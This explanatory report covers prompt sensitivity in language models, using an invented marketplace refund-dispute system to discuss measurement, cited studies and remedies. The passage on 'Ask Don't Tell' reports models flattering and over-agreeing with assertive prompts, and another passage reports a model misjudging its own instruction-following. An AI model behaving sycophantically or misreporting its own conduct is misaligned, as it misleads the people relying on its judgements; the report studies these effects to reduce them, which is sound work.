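### Separating the wording from chance

Errica and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so most of the variation they measured came from the wording. Operators of many newer models can't do that, and sensitivity then mixes the effect of wording with run-to-run variation. Here are three invented disputes, all of which staff would grant, with the number of times the model grants each one in five repeats:

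| Dispute | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel arrived empty | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Jumper a shade darker than its photograph | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Cracked vase, reported by the person who got it as a gift | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The parcel has a sensitivity of 0, the jumper 0.86 and the vase 0.97. The jumper and the vase have similar scores for different reasons. The model's decision on the vase depends entirely on how the rule is worded, but the model gives no consistent answer on the jumper under any wording, so rewriting the rule would not fix the jumper.

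For the jumper, two runs with the same wording disagree 48% of the time and two runs with different wordings disagree 41% of the time, so there is no sign that the wording matters. For the vase, the figures are 0% and 60%, which suggests that the wording does matter.

This works in general. If wording *a* grants a dispute with probability p_a, two runs of it disagree with probability 2p_a(1 − p_a). A run of *a* and a run of *b* disagree with probability p_a(1 − p_b) + p_b(1 − p_a). Subtracting the average disagreement within the two wordings from the disagreement between them leaves

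between − within = (p_a − p_b)²

The result is zero whenever both wordings grant the dispute equally often, even if the individual runs vary widely. The marketplace did the same calculation when it subtracted the 10 decisions that changed on a repeat run from the 40 that changed after a rewording.

Majority decisions reduce the effect of chance but don't remove it. If the model grants a dispute 70% of the time with the same wording, two single runs disagree 42% of the time, and the majorities from two batches of five still disagree about 27% of the time. Some of the 24 flips could therefore be due to chance. A change from 3–2 to 2–3 between wordings is weak evidence that the wording affected the decision, but a change from 5–0 to 0–5 is hard to explain by chance.

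### How many disputes and wordings are enough

A test that finds no flips doesn't prove that the flip rate is zero. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no flips in 300 independent disputes would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. Finding no flips in 300 disputes rules out only rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence. When a test finds no flips, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of disputes. For 200 disputes it is 1.5%, which would still mean 150 buyers a month.

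Repeats don't lower this limit, because 5,000 calls about 200 disputes still cover only 200 disputes. The 12% in the example also comes from only 200 disputes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 17%. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, the marketplace would need about 3,000 disputes.

Five wordings is also a small sample of the ways to write a rule. If one sensible wording in ten caused trouble, a test of five would miss the problem 59% of the time. Errica and colleagues chose 30 wordings after finding that more made little difference to their averages. With a fixed budget, testing more wordings means testing fewer disputes or running fewer repeats. An operator can reasonably start with few repeats and add more only for disputes whose decision has changed at least once.

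### Why there is rarely one best wording

Sadrieh's results suggest that when wording matters, an operator who picks the best wording and keeps it often solves less than half the problem.

The thesis used four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Sadrieh trained them on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others, covering tasks such as logical inference and common sense. Each test dataset had 5 to 15 templates. The models always took the most probable token, so chance had little effect on their answers.

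Sadrieh uses two measures of how much scores change from template to template. Overall variance is based on the average score across all the questions, and per-example variance is based on the score on a single question. The main version of the per-example measure leaves out questions that a model never gets right, because failing every time would otherwise count as perfect stability.

To connect the two, Sadrieh compares gaps between best and worst. If s_jl is the score on question *j* with template *l*, and there are *m* questions,

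overall span = max_l (1/m) Σ_j s_jl − min_l (1/m) Σ_j s_jl

per-example span = (1/m) Σ_j (max_l s_jl − min_l s_jl)

interaction share = 1 − overall span / per-example span

The interaction share is zero if the same template is best and the same template is worst for every question. It approaches 1 if each question has its own best and worst templates. The two refund wordings that were equally accurate but disagreed on 24 disputes have an overall span of zero and a per-example span of 12%, so their interaction share is 1. If one wording had been right in 20 of the 24, the overall span would be 8 points and the share would fall to a third.

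By this measure, the interaction between wording and example accounted for 54% of per-example variability across all the models and datasets. It exceeded 70% on ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, and on WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It was 15% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion task, because a few templates did badly on nearly every example.

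With the share at 54%, switching from the worst template to the best recovers less than half of the per-example gap. The best template overall still does worse than some other template on many questions, and nobody knows in advance which ones. The share may be lower for stronger models. It fell from 66% to 41% between the smaller and the larger Qwen model, though much less between the two Llama models. The 54% is therefore a poor guide to the share for a leading commercial model, but the marketplace can calculate its own figure from its 5,000 calls.

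Sadrieh mainly aimed to eliminate this dependence on wording by training the models on many wordings of each question. Mixing all the wordings at random gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models, and it beat training on a single wording for all four, by 1.4 to 4.1 points. It did not reliably make the answers to individual questions steadier.

One likely reason is that different wordings of a question push the weights in different directions during training. In the smaller Llama model, at least two wordings pushed a weight in opposite directions in 57% of cases, and averaging across wordings cancelled about a fifth of the change. Sadrieh developed two methods, Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE, that find the stronger direction for each weight and ignore the wordings that push the other way.

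These methods roughly halved per-example variance on the two small models but somewhat reduced accuracy on one of them. They lost their advantage on the two 8-billion-weight models, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA. Steadier answers weren't always better. Of six especially unstable questions, the small Llama model trained with Prompt-TIES answered four the same way under every template, including one it got wrong every time. The marketplace can't use these methods because they require training the model.

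### How large the effect is

Published estimates of prompt sensitivity differ widely. Sadrieh's review of earlier work summarises the best-known large estimates, which date from 2024. Sclar and colleagues changed only formatting, such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points. Mizrahi and colleagues evaluated 6.5 million instances across 20 models and 39 tasks, and found that rewording a question could change which model scored best. Cao and colleagues looked for the worst prompts and found that Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38% with its worst prompt and about 45 percentage points more with its best. Scores varied slightly more across prompts for the 70-billion-weight model than for the 7-billion-weight one.

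The 76-point gap is the largest that Sclar and colleagues found, so it shows how large the effect can be but is little evidence of what a typical rewording does. The same is true of the results for Cao and colleagues' worst prompts. Mizrahi and colleagues' study is better evidence that the problem was widespread. But these figures compare average scores, which can't show how many individual answers changed. The Llama 2 models are also long out of date.

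Some of the measured effect may also come from the scoring. Many earlier studies looked for an answer in one exact format or compared the probabilities of a few fixed options. These rigid methods mark a correct answer wrong if it comes in an unexpected form, and changing the wording of a question often changes the form of the answer. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 wordings each. On the science benchmark ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small open model, had a standard deviation of 0.28 across wordings under rigid scoring. The deviation fell to 0.005 when another language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. Well-designed scoring rules for mathematics problems did about as well as the AI judge, so the improvement came from recognising correct answers in any form.

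Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either right under all 12 wordings or wrong under all 12, which the researchers take as further evidence that wording has little effect. For the other 27%, at least one wording changed whether the answer was right. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, that share was 48%. The flip rate between any two wordings would be lower, because 12 wordings give each question more chances to change. Even so, average accuracy barely moved while a substantial minority of individual answers did, which is the pattern Sadrieh warns about.

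Rigid scoring should be a minor problem for the marketplace, because its schema limits the model to a few labels. If the label changes from "grant" to "deny", the decision itself has changed.

A second explanation is that the prompts were underspecified. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, point out that many studies used prompts with no instructions and no list of permitted labels, a more basic omission than a refund policy that doesn't mention gifts. They compared 10 such prompts with 10 that stated the task and the labels, using Llama models of 3, 8 and 13 billion weights.

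On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the fuller prompts raised the 8-billion-weight base model's average accuracy from 44% to 57% and cut the standard deviation across prompts from 14.4 points to 0.6. On movie-review sentiment, the standard deviation fell from 7.3 points to 4.3. But on news classification, the fuller prompts often lowered accuracy and made it vary more. Errica and colleagues had found similarly mixed results when they added a description of each label. On one dataset, the descriptions cut the sensitivity of Mixtral, an open model, from 0.203 to 0.013, but on another they raised Llama 3's from 0.157 to 0.213.

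Pecher and colleagues make a good case that some alarming results came from prompts that no competent operator would use. They compare average accuracy, so their results don't show how often individual answers flip, and they tested only small models. The marketplace's rule already states the task and the labels, as the fuller prompts do, but 4.3 points remained on sentiment even with those prompts, so the marketplace probably shouldn't expect the problem to disappear.

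### Newer models and agents

The best recent figures are for agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. The tests used GAIA, a set of research tasks involving websites and files, and τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service in which the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers ran each task five times unchanged, and also ran five rewordings of it written by GPT-4o.

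Their measure of run-to-run variation, called outcome consistency, is unrelated to Errica and colleagues' consistency. If the agent succeeds at task *t* in a share p_t of its runs, and there are *T* tasks,

C_out = (1/T) Σ_t (2p_t − 1)²

The paper gives the example of an airline agent that approves a refund request in three runs out of five and denies it in the other two. If approving the refund is the right outcome, that task scores 0.04. Four successes out of five would score 0.36. These scores are much lower than a plain percentage would be, but they are easy to convert. With five runs per task, the share of pairs of runs with different results is 1.25 × (1 − C_out) / 2.

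Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same team maintains, gives scores from 0.55 to 0.87. This means that, depending on the model, one run succeeded and the other failed in 8% to 28% of pairs of identical runs. The team set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it. The current scores are better to quote than the preprint's, in which an error gave a zero to every task whose five runs didn't all succeed or all fail.

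To measure the effect of wording, Rabanser and colleagues divide accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals, and cap the result at 1:

R_prompt = min(Acc_reworded / Acc_original, 1)

The tracker's scores range from 0.76 to 0.96, so the most sensitive model lost about a quarter of its successes. But each score is a ratio of averages, so flips in opposite directions cancel out. The marketplace's two equally accurate wordings would score 1, even though they led to different answers on 12% of disputes.

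Princeton's separate results for the airline tasks show why the ratio needs careful reading: *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The last column below applies the conversion to their consistency scores.

| Model | Accuracy | Prompt robustness | Outcome consistency | Pairs of identical runs with different results |
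|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 1.000 | 0.761 | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.872 | 0.795 | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 1.000 | 0.829 | 11% |

Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, has a perfect robustness score but fails four tasks in five. GPT-5.5 has the same score and is much more useful, yet 11% of its pairs of identical runs ended differently. With a model like that, if you ran each of two wordings only once, you would see many differences even if the wording had no effect.

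The airline test is also small. It uses only 26 of the original 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. GPT-5.2's lower robustness score amounts to about two extra failures. Even a model with no flips on 26 tasks could have a true flip rate as high as 11%. The rewordings realistically imitate customers' typos, abbreviations and unfinished sentences, so a low score may reflect messy typing as well as a change of words. They also alter the customer's request, whereas the marketplace mainly wants to know what happens when it edits its policy.

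Rabanser and colleagues nevertheless found a fairly clear trend of accuracy rising much faster than reliability over two years of releases. The newest models were usually a little less sensitive to rewording, but Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable overall than their predecessors on the GAIA benchmark. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency, possibly because a more capable model has more ways to approach a task.

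Other recent work adds little on current models. *ReliabilityBench* has a promising design because it varies repeats, rewordings and tool failures together, as they would occur in practice, but its results are for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) lists prompt sensitivity among the problems that persisted through every generation of GPT, but it is a review of documents and includes no new tests. The newest model in Princeton's tracker dates from May 2026, before Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, so an operator choosing between those two would have to measure their flip rates itself.

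## Finding why an answer flips and steadying it

Suppose the marketplace's test finds 24 disputes that get opposite decisions under two wordings of the refund rule. Staff can't tell from the count what to change, because a decision may flip when the question hints at an answer, when a worked example contradicts the rule, or when the provider's computers add the same numbers in a different order. A remedy for one of these causes can be useless against another, so it helps to find the cause first.

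### How equivalent sentences come apart inside a model

A model converts each token of a prompt into a long list of numbers, known as a hidden state. A series of layers then recalculates each list, taking the earlier tokens into account. The final layer's list for the last token determines the scores for the next token. "Buyer" and "customer" start as different lists, which wouldn't matter if the layers then made the lists for the two prompts converge.

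Liu and Chu (2026) found in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* that the layers of small language models push the hidden states of equivalent prompts apart. They first tested an image classifier, whose middle layers pulled pictures of the same kind of object closer together. They then gave equivalent prompts to 11 language models with up to 4 billion weights. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the prompts' hidden states grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones.

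Let Δ*h* be the difference between the two hidden states at some layer, *p* the probability of the right answer, and *g* the slope, meaning how steeply log *p* changes as the hidden state changes. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats a curve as a straight line over a short distance, then gives an approximate limit:

|Δ log p| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖

The slope shrank in later layers, but the distance grew faster than the slope shrank, so the limit rose. A high limit only means that the answer could change, and the straight-line approximation becomes less accurate as the distance grows. Liu and Chu's better evidence comes from an intervention in which forcing the distance to zero at one layer made the models less sensitive to wording.

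They also found that, in one 4-billion-weight model, typing errors moved the hidden states more than stray spaces, capitals and punctuation did, and synonyms moved them least. A typing error breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens, whereas a synonym leaves most of the prompt intact. A buyer who types "jakcet" may therefore affect the model more than a support team that changes "buyer" to "customer".

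In nine of the 11 models, the template around a question also explained more of the variation in the right answer's score than the question did. This variation doesn't necessarily change the model's answer, because a template that raises all the answers' scores equally leaves their probabilities unchanged.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked instead at how combinations of words affect an answer. In "He is a green hand", the words "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, which neither means alone. If *v* is the log odds that the model gives the right answer, the joint effect of two words is

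I(green, hand) = v(both) − v(green only) − v(hand only) + v(neither)

where the researchers mask whichever words are missing. Larger combinations work the same way, and all the effects, added to a baseline, equal the model's actual log odds.

One of their examples is the question "which animal does NOT lay eggs", with chickens, dogs, frogs and turtles as the options. A model correctly chose dogs, then switched to chickens when the researchers changed the heading "Answers" to "ANSWERS". The effect of "lay" and "eggs" together fell only from 0.62 to 0.61, but the effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" together fell from 0.52 to −0.06, so the combination that captured the point of the question no longer supported the right answer.

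Qin and colleagues tested 50 open models on multiple-choice questions, using five templates that differed slightly in formatting. When a model's answer changed, about half of the important combinations had switched from supporting the right answer to opposing it, or the reverse. Most of the important combinations also changed substantially when the answer stayed the same. A model's answer to a dispute may therefore be less stable than it looks, even if it never flipped in the marketplace's test.

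Four factors reduced sensitivity:

- training the model to follow instructions
- a larger number of weights
- a dense design, which uses all the weights for every token, instead of a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of them
- worked examples in the prompt

Of the four factors, an operator can add only examples. The other three require choosing a different model, and providers of the leading closed models rarely publish their models' size or design. The first example usually brought the biggest improvement. All four factors mainly steadied combinations of a few words and did little for combinations of many. The marketplace's exception for agreed differences depends on who agreed to what and when, so examples may help least with such clauses.

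Operators can't see hidden states or word combinations through a provider's service, so they have to vary one part of the prompt at a time and see which decisions change.

### Questions that hint at an answer

The prompts "The buyer received the wrong jacket. Confirm that a refund is due" and "Is a refund due for this jacket?" can describe the same dispute, but the first encourages agreement, and models often agree. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy and link it to training that rewards answers people like.

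In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, measured how much the form of a prompt affects a model's reply. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable subjects, such as whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta, and turned each into ten assertions about the same claim. The assertions varied in whether they affirmed or denied the claim, how certain they sounded, and whether the opinion belonged to "I" or "the user". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to all 440 prompts, and two AI graders scored the replies for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults.

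Assertions scored 24 percentage points higher on sycophancy than questions, which produced almost none. Replies became more sycophantic as the prompt moved from a plain statement to "I believe" and then to "I am convinced". Opinions attributed to "the user" had a somewhat weaker effect than those attributed to "I".

The researchers then tried several remedies on the assertions. Untreated assertions scored 1.13 on their statistical scale, where lower means less sycophantic. Telling the model not to be sycophantic lowered the score to 0.51, and telling it to rephrase the assertion as a question before answering lowered it to 0.16. The best result, −0.55, came from having one model write the question and another answer it without seeing the original assertion. The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* summary recommends that developers put the rephrasing instruction in the system prompt.

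These were short conversations about questions with no clear right answer, and the graders scored the tone of replies that were 150 to 200 words long. The 24 points therefore do not estimate how many refund decisions would flip. GPT-4o was also much more sycophantic than the two newer models, so the effect may be smaller in current models.

The operator's own instructions can also hint at an answer. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave three small models the same pairs of sentences, with instructions that emphasised either agreement or contradiction between the sentences. The emphasis changed the models' judgements. In the marketplace's prompt, "Check this claim for signs of abuse" might similarly bias the model against the buyer.

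The direction of the flips helps to show whether the wording hints at an answer. Suppose the marketplace asks "Should we grant this refund?" in one version and "Should we deny this refund?" in the other. If the answers match the verb in 21 of 24 flips, the verb is probably responsible. If the flips split evenly, with 12 in each direction, the cause is probably something else.

A neutral question names every permitted outcome, as in "Does the rule require 'grant', 'deny' or 'refer'?" The marketplace could also use a separate request to turn the buyer's complaint into a question, such as "Did the jacket's colour differ from the listing?" That step can lose details, and a neutral question at the end doesn't remove the buyer's messages from the file, even when they insist five times that the listing was a lie.

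### Reversed comparisons, option order and formatting

"Did the first person spend more than the second?" and "Did the second person spend less than the first?" mean the same thing. In *More or Less Wrong*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) tested whether such differences in wording matter. They wrote 300 simple arithmetic problems comparing two people, each with 14 versions of the prompt, and gave them to six models from the GPT, Claude and Qwen families. The correct answer was always "more", "less" or "equal".

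The models' mistakes usually leaned towards whichever of those words the prompt contained. Adding "equal" made some models wrongly answer "equal" in up to 94% of the cases where that mistake was possible, though they rarely made it with neutral wording. The wording biased the two larger GPT and Claude models less.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 didn't always lean towards the word in the prompt. It wrongly answered "more" in 20% of possible cases when the question contained "more", but in over 50% when a sentence before or after the question suggested "less". This may be partly because the suggestion described the first person and the answer described the second, who spent more if the first spent less. An operator therefore can't correct for the bias by a fixed amount in the same direction every time.

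The order in which a prompt mentions two things can also matter. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten open models questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer. They asked for the higher value in some versions and the lower in others, and tested each pair in both orders. Order was the strongest of the three shortcuts they studied. The smallest Qwen model was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item came in the position the model favoured. Models also tended to pick the better-known item as the bigger one.

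Many of these models had the information they needed, since comparing the lengths a model gave for each river separately produced more right answers than asking it which river was longer. This suggests that for any numerical comparison, the model should extract the two values and ordinary software should compare them. For a charging cable, the marketplace could ask the model for the advertised and delivered lengths, then calculate the difference. This won't help when the dispute isn't about numbers, such as when a jacket arrives in the wrong colour.

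Preferences are harder because there are no values to extract. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of names. Under the two least consistent wordings, no ranking of the names could match more than about 72% of the choices. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found large inconsistencies between ways of asking and advises designers to check a model's preferences against people's. It adds that people are inconsistent too, so the fair comparison is with the human judgements the model would replace.

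The marketplace can test for an order effect by listing the outcomes as "grant, deny, refer" in one run and "refer, deny, grant" in another. If decisions depend on an outcome's position, it can run both orders and send disagreements to staff, so that the order doesn't determine the outcome. This doubles the number of requests and doesn't show which answer was right.

Formatting needs a similar test. Software should assemble every prompt from one template, with the same headings, separators and capitals, so that nobody changes them by accident. A fixed template makes decisions vary less, but they can still depend on arbitrary details of the layout, such as whether it uses "Answers" or "ANSWERS".

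### Examples that contradict the rule

The marketplace's prompt includes past staff decisions, some of which may predate the sentence about gifts. If staff refused gift recipients in ten of those decisions and the new rule allows them, the model has to follow either the rule or the pattern.

Camassa and Shiller (2026) studied this conflict in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*. A user told a model to give a certain kind of answer to every question, such as always replying "USA". The researchers then inserted 1 to 50 exchanges in which the assistant appeared to have disobeyed, for example by always replying "EU", and asked one more question. They ran 420 trials at a temperature of zero for each combination of 13 models and 16 instructions.

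Some instructions required one fixed phrase, while others required a full answer in a particular language, style or programming language. The figures below show how often some of the models followed the instruction, averaged over all conversation lengths.

| Model | One fixed phrase | Full, varied answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 10% | 57% |
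| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 19% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% |

After three contradictory exchanges, seven of the 13 models followed the fixed-phrase instructions half the time or less. Scores on two standard benchmarks didn't predict which models would keep following the instructions, and Camassa and Shiller couldn't explain why Llama did so well.

In a follow-up experiment more relevant to the marketplace, the researchers had three models read each question and label it "science" or "humanities". The models were about as easy to mislead as they were with fixed phrases, even though they had to understand the question to label it. They were harder to mislead when they wrote a few sentences of varied text, even on a topic unrelated to the question. The variety of the output seems to matter most, possibly because models copy a repeated word more readily than they copy a way of writing. A prompt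 full of past disputes that end in "deny" looks more like the labelling task than the varied text.

The content of the instruction mattered too. Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions to state something true or consistent with its training 87% of the time, but followed instructions to state the opposite 6% of the time. Contradictory examples are therefore likely to do more damage when an operator's rule goes against what the model would normally say.

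Even one bad example may influence a model. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) showed models three examples of one arithmetic rule and one of another, and detected both rules in the models' hidden states. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) gave a word a new definition, added one sentence using it, and found that how a model read the word depended on how the sentence related to the definition. The refund rule defines a significant difference as one that might have changed a buyer's choice. An example that calls a scratch "not significant because the item still works" would introduce a competing definition.

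The simplest check is to run the disputes again without the examples. If the flips stop, staff should look for examples that share a feature with the affected disputes. Asking the model whether it will follow the rule is a poor substitute. Llama 3.3 predicted that it would follow the instruction in 14% of trials but did so in 93%.

The marketplace should re-decide every old example under the current rule and replace those whose outcome changes. It should also start a new conversation for each dispute. Otherwise the model's earlier decisions act as further examples, and a run of refusals in the morning could affect a claim in the afternoon. Examples that follow the current rule can still mislead the model if nearly all have the same outcome. Camassa and Shiller's test was deliberately severe, though, since every earlier answer broke the instruction and appeared to be the model's own. A few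 outdated examples under a clear heading may do less harm.

### When the same prompt gives different answers

Sometimes the answer changes even when the prompt stays the same. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent one prompt to an open Qwen model 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different responses, according to *The Unseen Variable*.

The explanation begins with rounding. A computer stores a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the total. The forum post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme case:

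(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first sum, 0.1 is too small to register when added to such a large number. In the second, the large numbers cancel out before the computer adds 0.1.

In a 2025 post that Willison (2025) quotes, Thinking Machines argued that the order varies mainly because the number of other requests on the server varies. A provider processes requests from many customers together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on traffic. The software may divide up its sums differently for a large batch than for a small one, which changes the rounding. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because a graphics chip performs many calculations at once and they finish unpredictably. Thinking Machines argued that this is not the main cause, because a model's calculations usually contain no step that depends on which one finishes first.

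The marketplace's prompt can therefore produce slightly different token scores at noon and at midnight. This rarely matters when one token is well ahead. If two are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that token.

Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, and all 1,000 responses came out identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the method to SGLang, a program for running open models. It made responses take about 34% longer on average, compared with 61.5% in Thinking Machines' own version. SGLang can also repeat a random draw exactly, so a temperature above zero doesn't prevent identical results. An operator that runs an open model can turn this on, but a customer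 of a closed model depends on the provider to do so.

Repeatable output would not solve the marketplace's problem with wording. In the earlier test, the model already made the same decision on the cracked vase every time it saw the same wording. Repeatable output could even hide a close call. Staff could tell from the mixed results for the dark jumper that the model had no settled answer. If the output were repeatable, the model might approve a refund for the jumper in all five runs, then in none of them after somebody added a comma.

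For an operator that can't control the server, the practical remedy is to repeat the request and take the majority answer, as the marketplace did in its test. This can't correct a model that usually gets the dispute wrong, and it won't steady the result when the model's answers split evenly between two options.

### How well the general remedies work

Some remedies don't target a single cause. An output schema, for example, controls only the form of an answer. When Shafiei and colleagues required answers in a fixed data format, the models' overall bias towards words in the prompt stayed the same, and the bias towards "equal" grew stronger in every model.

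There is better evidence for having the model reason more. In Shafiei and colleagues' test, asking for step-by-step reasoning in free text brought most error rates below 30%. Lehmann and colleagues found that asking for such reasoning made models of every size rely more on the figures they knew. In Camassa and Shiller's experiment, reasoning raised GPT-5.2's rate of following instructions from 57% to 92% for full answers, and Hermes 4 70B's from 2% to 68% for fixed phrases.

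The format of the reasoning also matters, however. Shafiei and colleagues got weaker results when the model had to put its reasoning and its answer in separate schema fields. The models often solved the problem but described the result using the word from the prompt, such as "Person A spends less" when the correct label was "more". Hermes sometimes arrived at the instruction in its reasoning and then copied the pattern anyway.

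Many current models reason by default, so the marketplace may already have most of this benefit. It can test a higher reasoning effort on its unstable disputes before paying for it on all 10,000. A model without built-in reasoning could write its reasons freely in one request and choose a label in a second request.

Worked examples helped every model that Qin and colleagues tested both with and without them. Together with Camassa and Shiller's results, this suggests using a few carefully checked examples with different outcomes. Adding all of the marketplace's past decisions would bring smaller gains and more chances of a contradiction.

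Calibration is an older method that measures a prompt's general bias towards one answer and removes it. The operator sends the usual prompt with "N/A" in place of the case. Suppose the model gives "grant" a probability of 60% and "deny" 40%. The prompt favours granting by odds of 1.5 to 1, so the operator divides the odds of "grant" in each real dispute by 1.5. If the model gives "grant" 55% in a dispute, calibration lowers that to about 45% and the answer changes to "deny".

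This wouldn't work with the marketplace's new rule, because an empty file should produce "refer". Staff could instead estimate the lean from disputes with agreed answers, but they would still need the model's probabilities, which some providers don't supply. A single correction can also remove only a lean that all disputes share, whereas Sadrieh found that a wording often helps some questions and hurts others.

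In automatic prompt search, a program rewrites the prompt. GEPA, a method from 2025, runs a prompt on sample cases, uses a language model to analyse the failures and propose changes, and tests the new versions. It keeps several candidates that each do best on some of the cases, which helps when no single wording is best for all of them, but the operator normally ends up using one prompt. The search also improves whatever score the operator gives it, and a more accurate prompt can be just as sensitive to the next edit, so an operator who wants fewer flips would have to choose a score that penalises them.

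Luck can also make the winning prompt look better than it is. Suppose 30 prompts each have a true accuracy of 80%. If each were tested on 200 disputes, its score would have a standard error of about 2.8 points, and if the prompts' errors were independent, the best would score around 86%. The exaggeration would probably be smaller in practice because the prompts would be tested on the same disputes, but the marketplace should still test the winner on disputes that the search never used. Yang and colleagues found that standard optimisers brought little benefit, which is another reason to fix missing requirements by hand first.

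### Voting across wordings

If no single wording is best, the marketplace can use several and take the majority decision. Suppose each of five wordings is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

P = 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

Voting would then cut the error rate from 20% to 6%. But if all five wordings fail on the same disputes, every vote is unanimous and the error rate stays at 20%.

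Real wordings will fall between these extremes, probably much nearer the second, because the same model processes all of them. In Hua and colleagues' test, a vote could have changed the outcome only for the 27% of questions that the model answered correctly under some wordings and incorrectly under others.

Suppose the marketplace's model is right on 65% of disputes under every wording and wrong on 15% under every wording. On the remaining 20%, each wording independently has a 75% chance of being right. A single wording is then right 80% of the time, as before, but a vote of five raises this only to about 83%. If the wordings were usually wrong on that 20%, voting would make the answers less accurate than using a single wording.

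Using different models instead of different wordings doesn't solve this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how 1,000 pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. To estimate how many independent votes the panel was worth, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

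Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. Its majority was right 72.0% of the time, while Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same individual error patterns predicted about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8%, and on two other datasets the best model beat the panel. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap.

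Voting is more useful for stability than for accuracy. If a model would grant the refund in a dispute under 80% of reasonable wordings, two wordings chosen at random produce different answers 32% of the time, but the majority answers from two random sets of five wordings differ only about 11% of the time. These rates are the same whether granting the refund is right or wrong.

A split vote also identifies disputes that need a person. In Kohli's test, the panel was right on 72% of pairs overall and 91% of those on which all nine models agreed. The marketplace could send any dispute with a 3–2 vote to its staff and accept the unanimous ones, while checking a sample of those because unanimous votes can still be wrong.

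Using five wordings for every dispute would take 50,000 requests a month instead of 10,000. The marketplace could send fewer by starting with two wordings and using the other three only if the first two disagree. This will miss disputes where the first two agree but another wording would give a different answer, so the marketplace should choose a pair that often disagreed in testing.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

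Several causes can affect the same dispute, so the marketplace should repeat its test after each change. Run-to-run variation comes first in the table because it can be mistaken for any of the others.

| Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run variation | Identical prompts give different decisions | Majority of several runs, or repeatable software on an open model |
| A gap in the criteria | Unstable disputes share a feature the rule doesn't mention | Add the missing rule |
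| A hint in the question | Most flips follow the hint | Neutral question that names every outcome |
| A reversed comparison | "More" and "less" versions contradict each other | Extract the values and compare them with software |
| Option order or formatting | Decisions change with position or layout | One fixed template, with both orders tested |
| Contradictory examples | Flips stop without the examples | Update the examples and start a new conversation for each dispute |
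| No clear cause | Each wording is steady, but flips follow no pattern | Vote across wordings and refer split votes to staff |

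## What wording alone cannot control

Suppose the marketplace has tried these remedies and its model still grants refunds to some buyers who complain after day 14. Someone on the team says that no prompt will fix it. This could mean that no possible prompt would make the model refuse those buyers, that such a prompt exists but nobody can find it, or that the team found a prompt that worked on the disputes it tested but failed on the next month's disputes.

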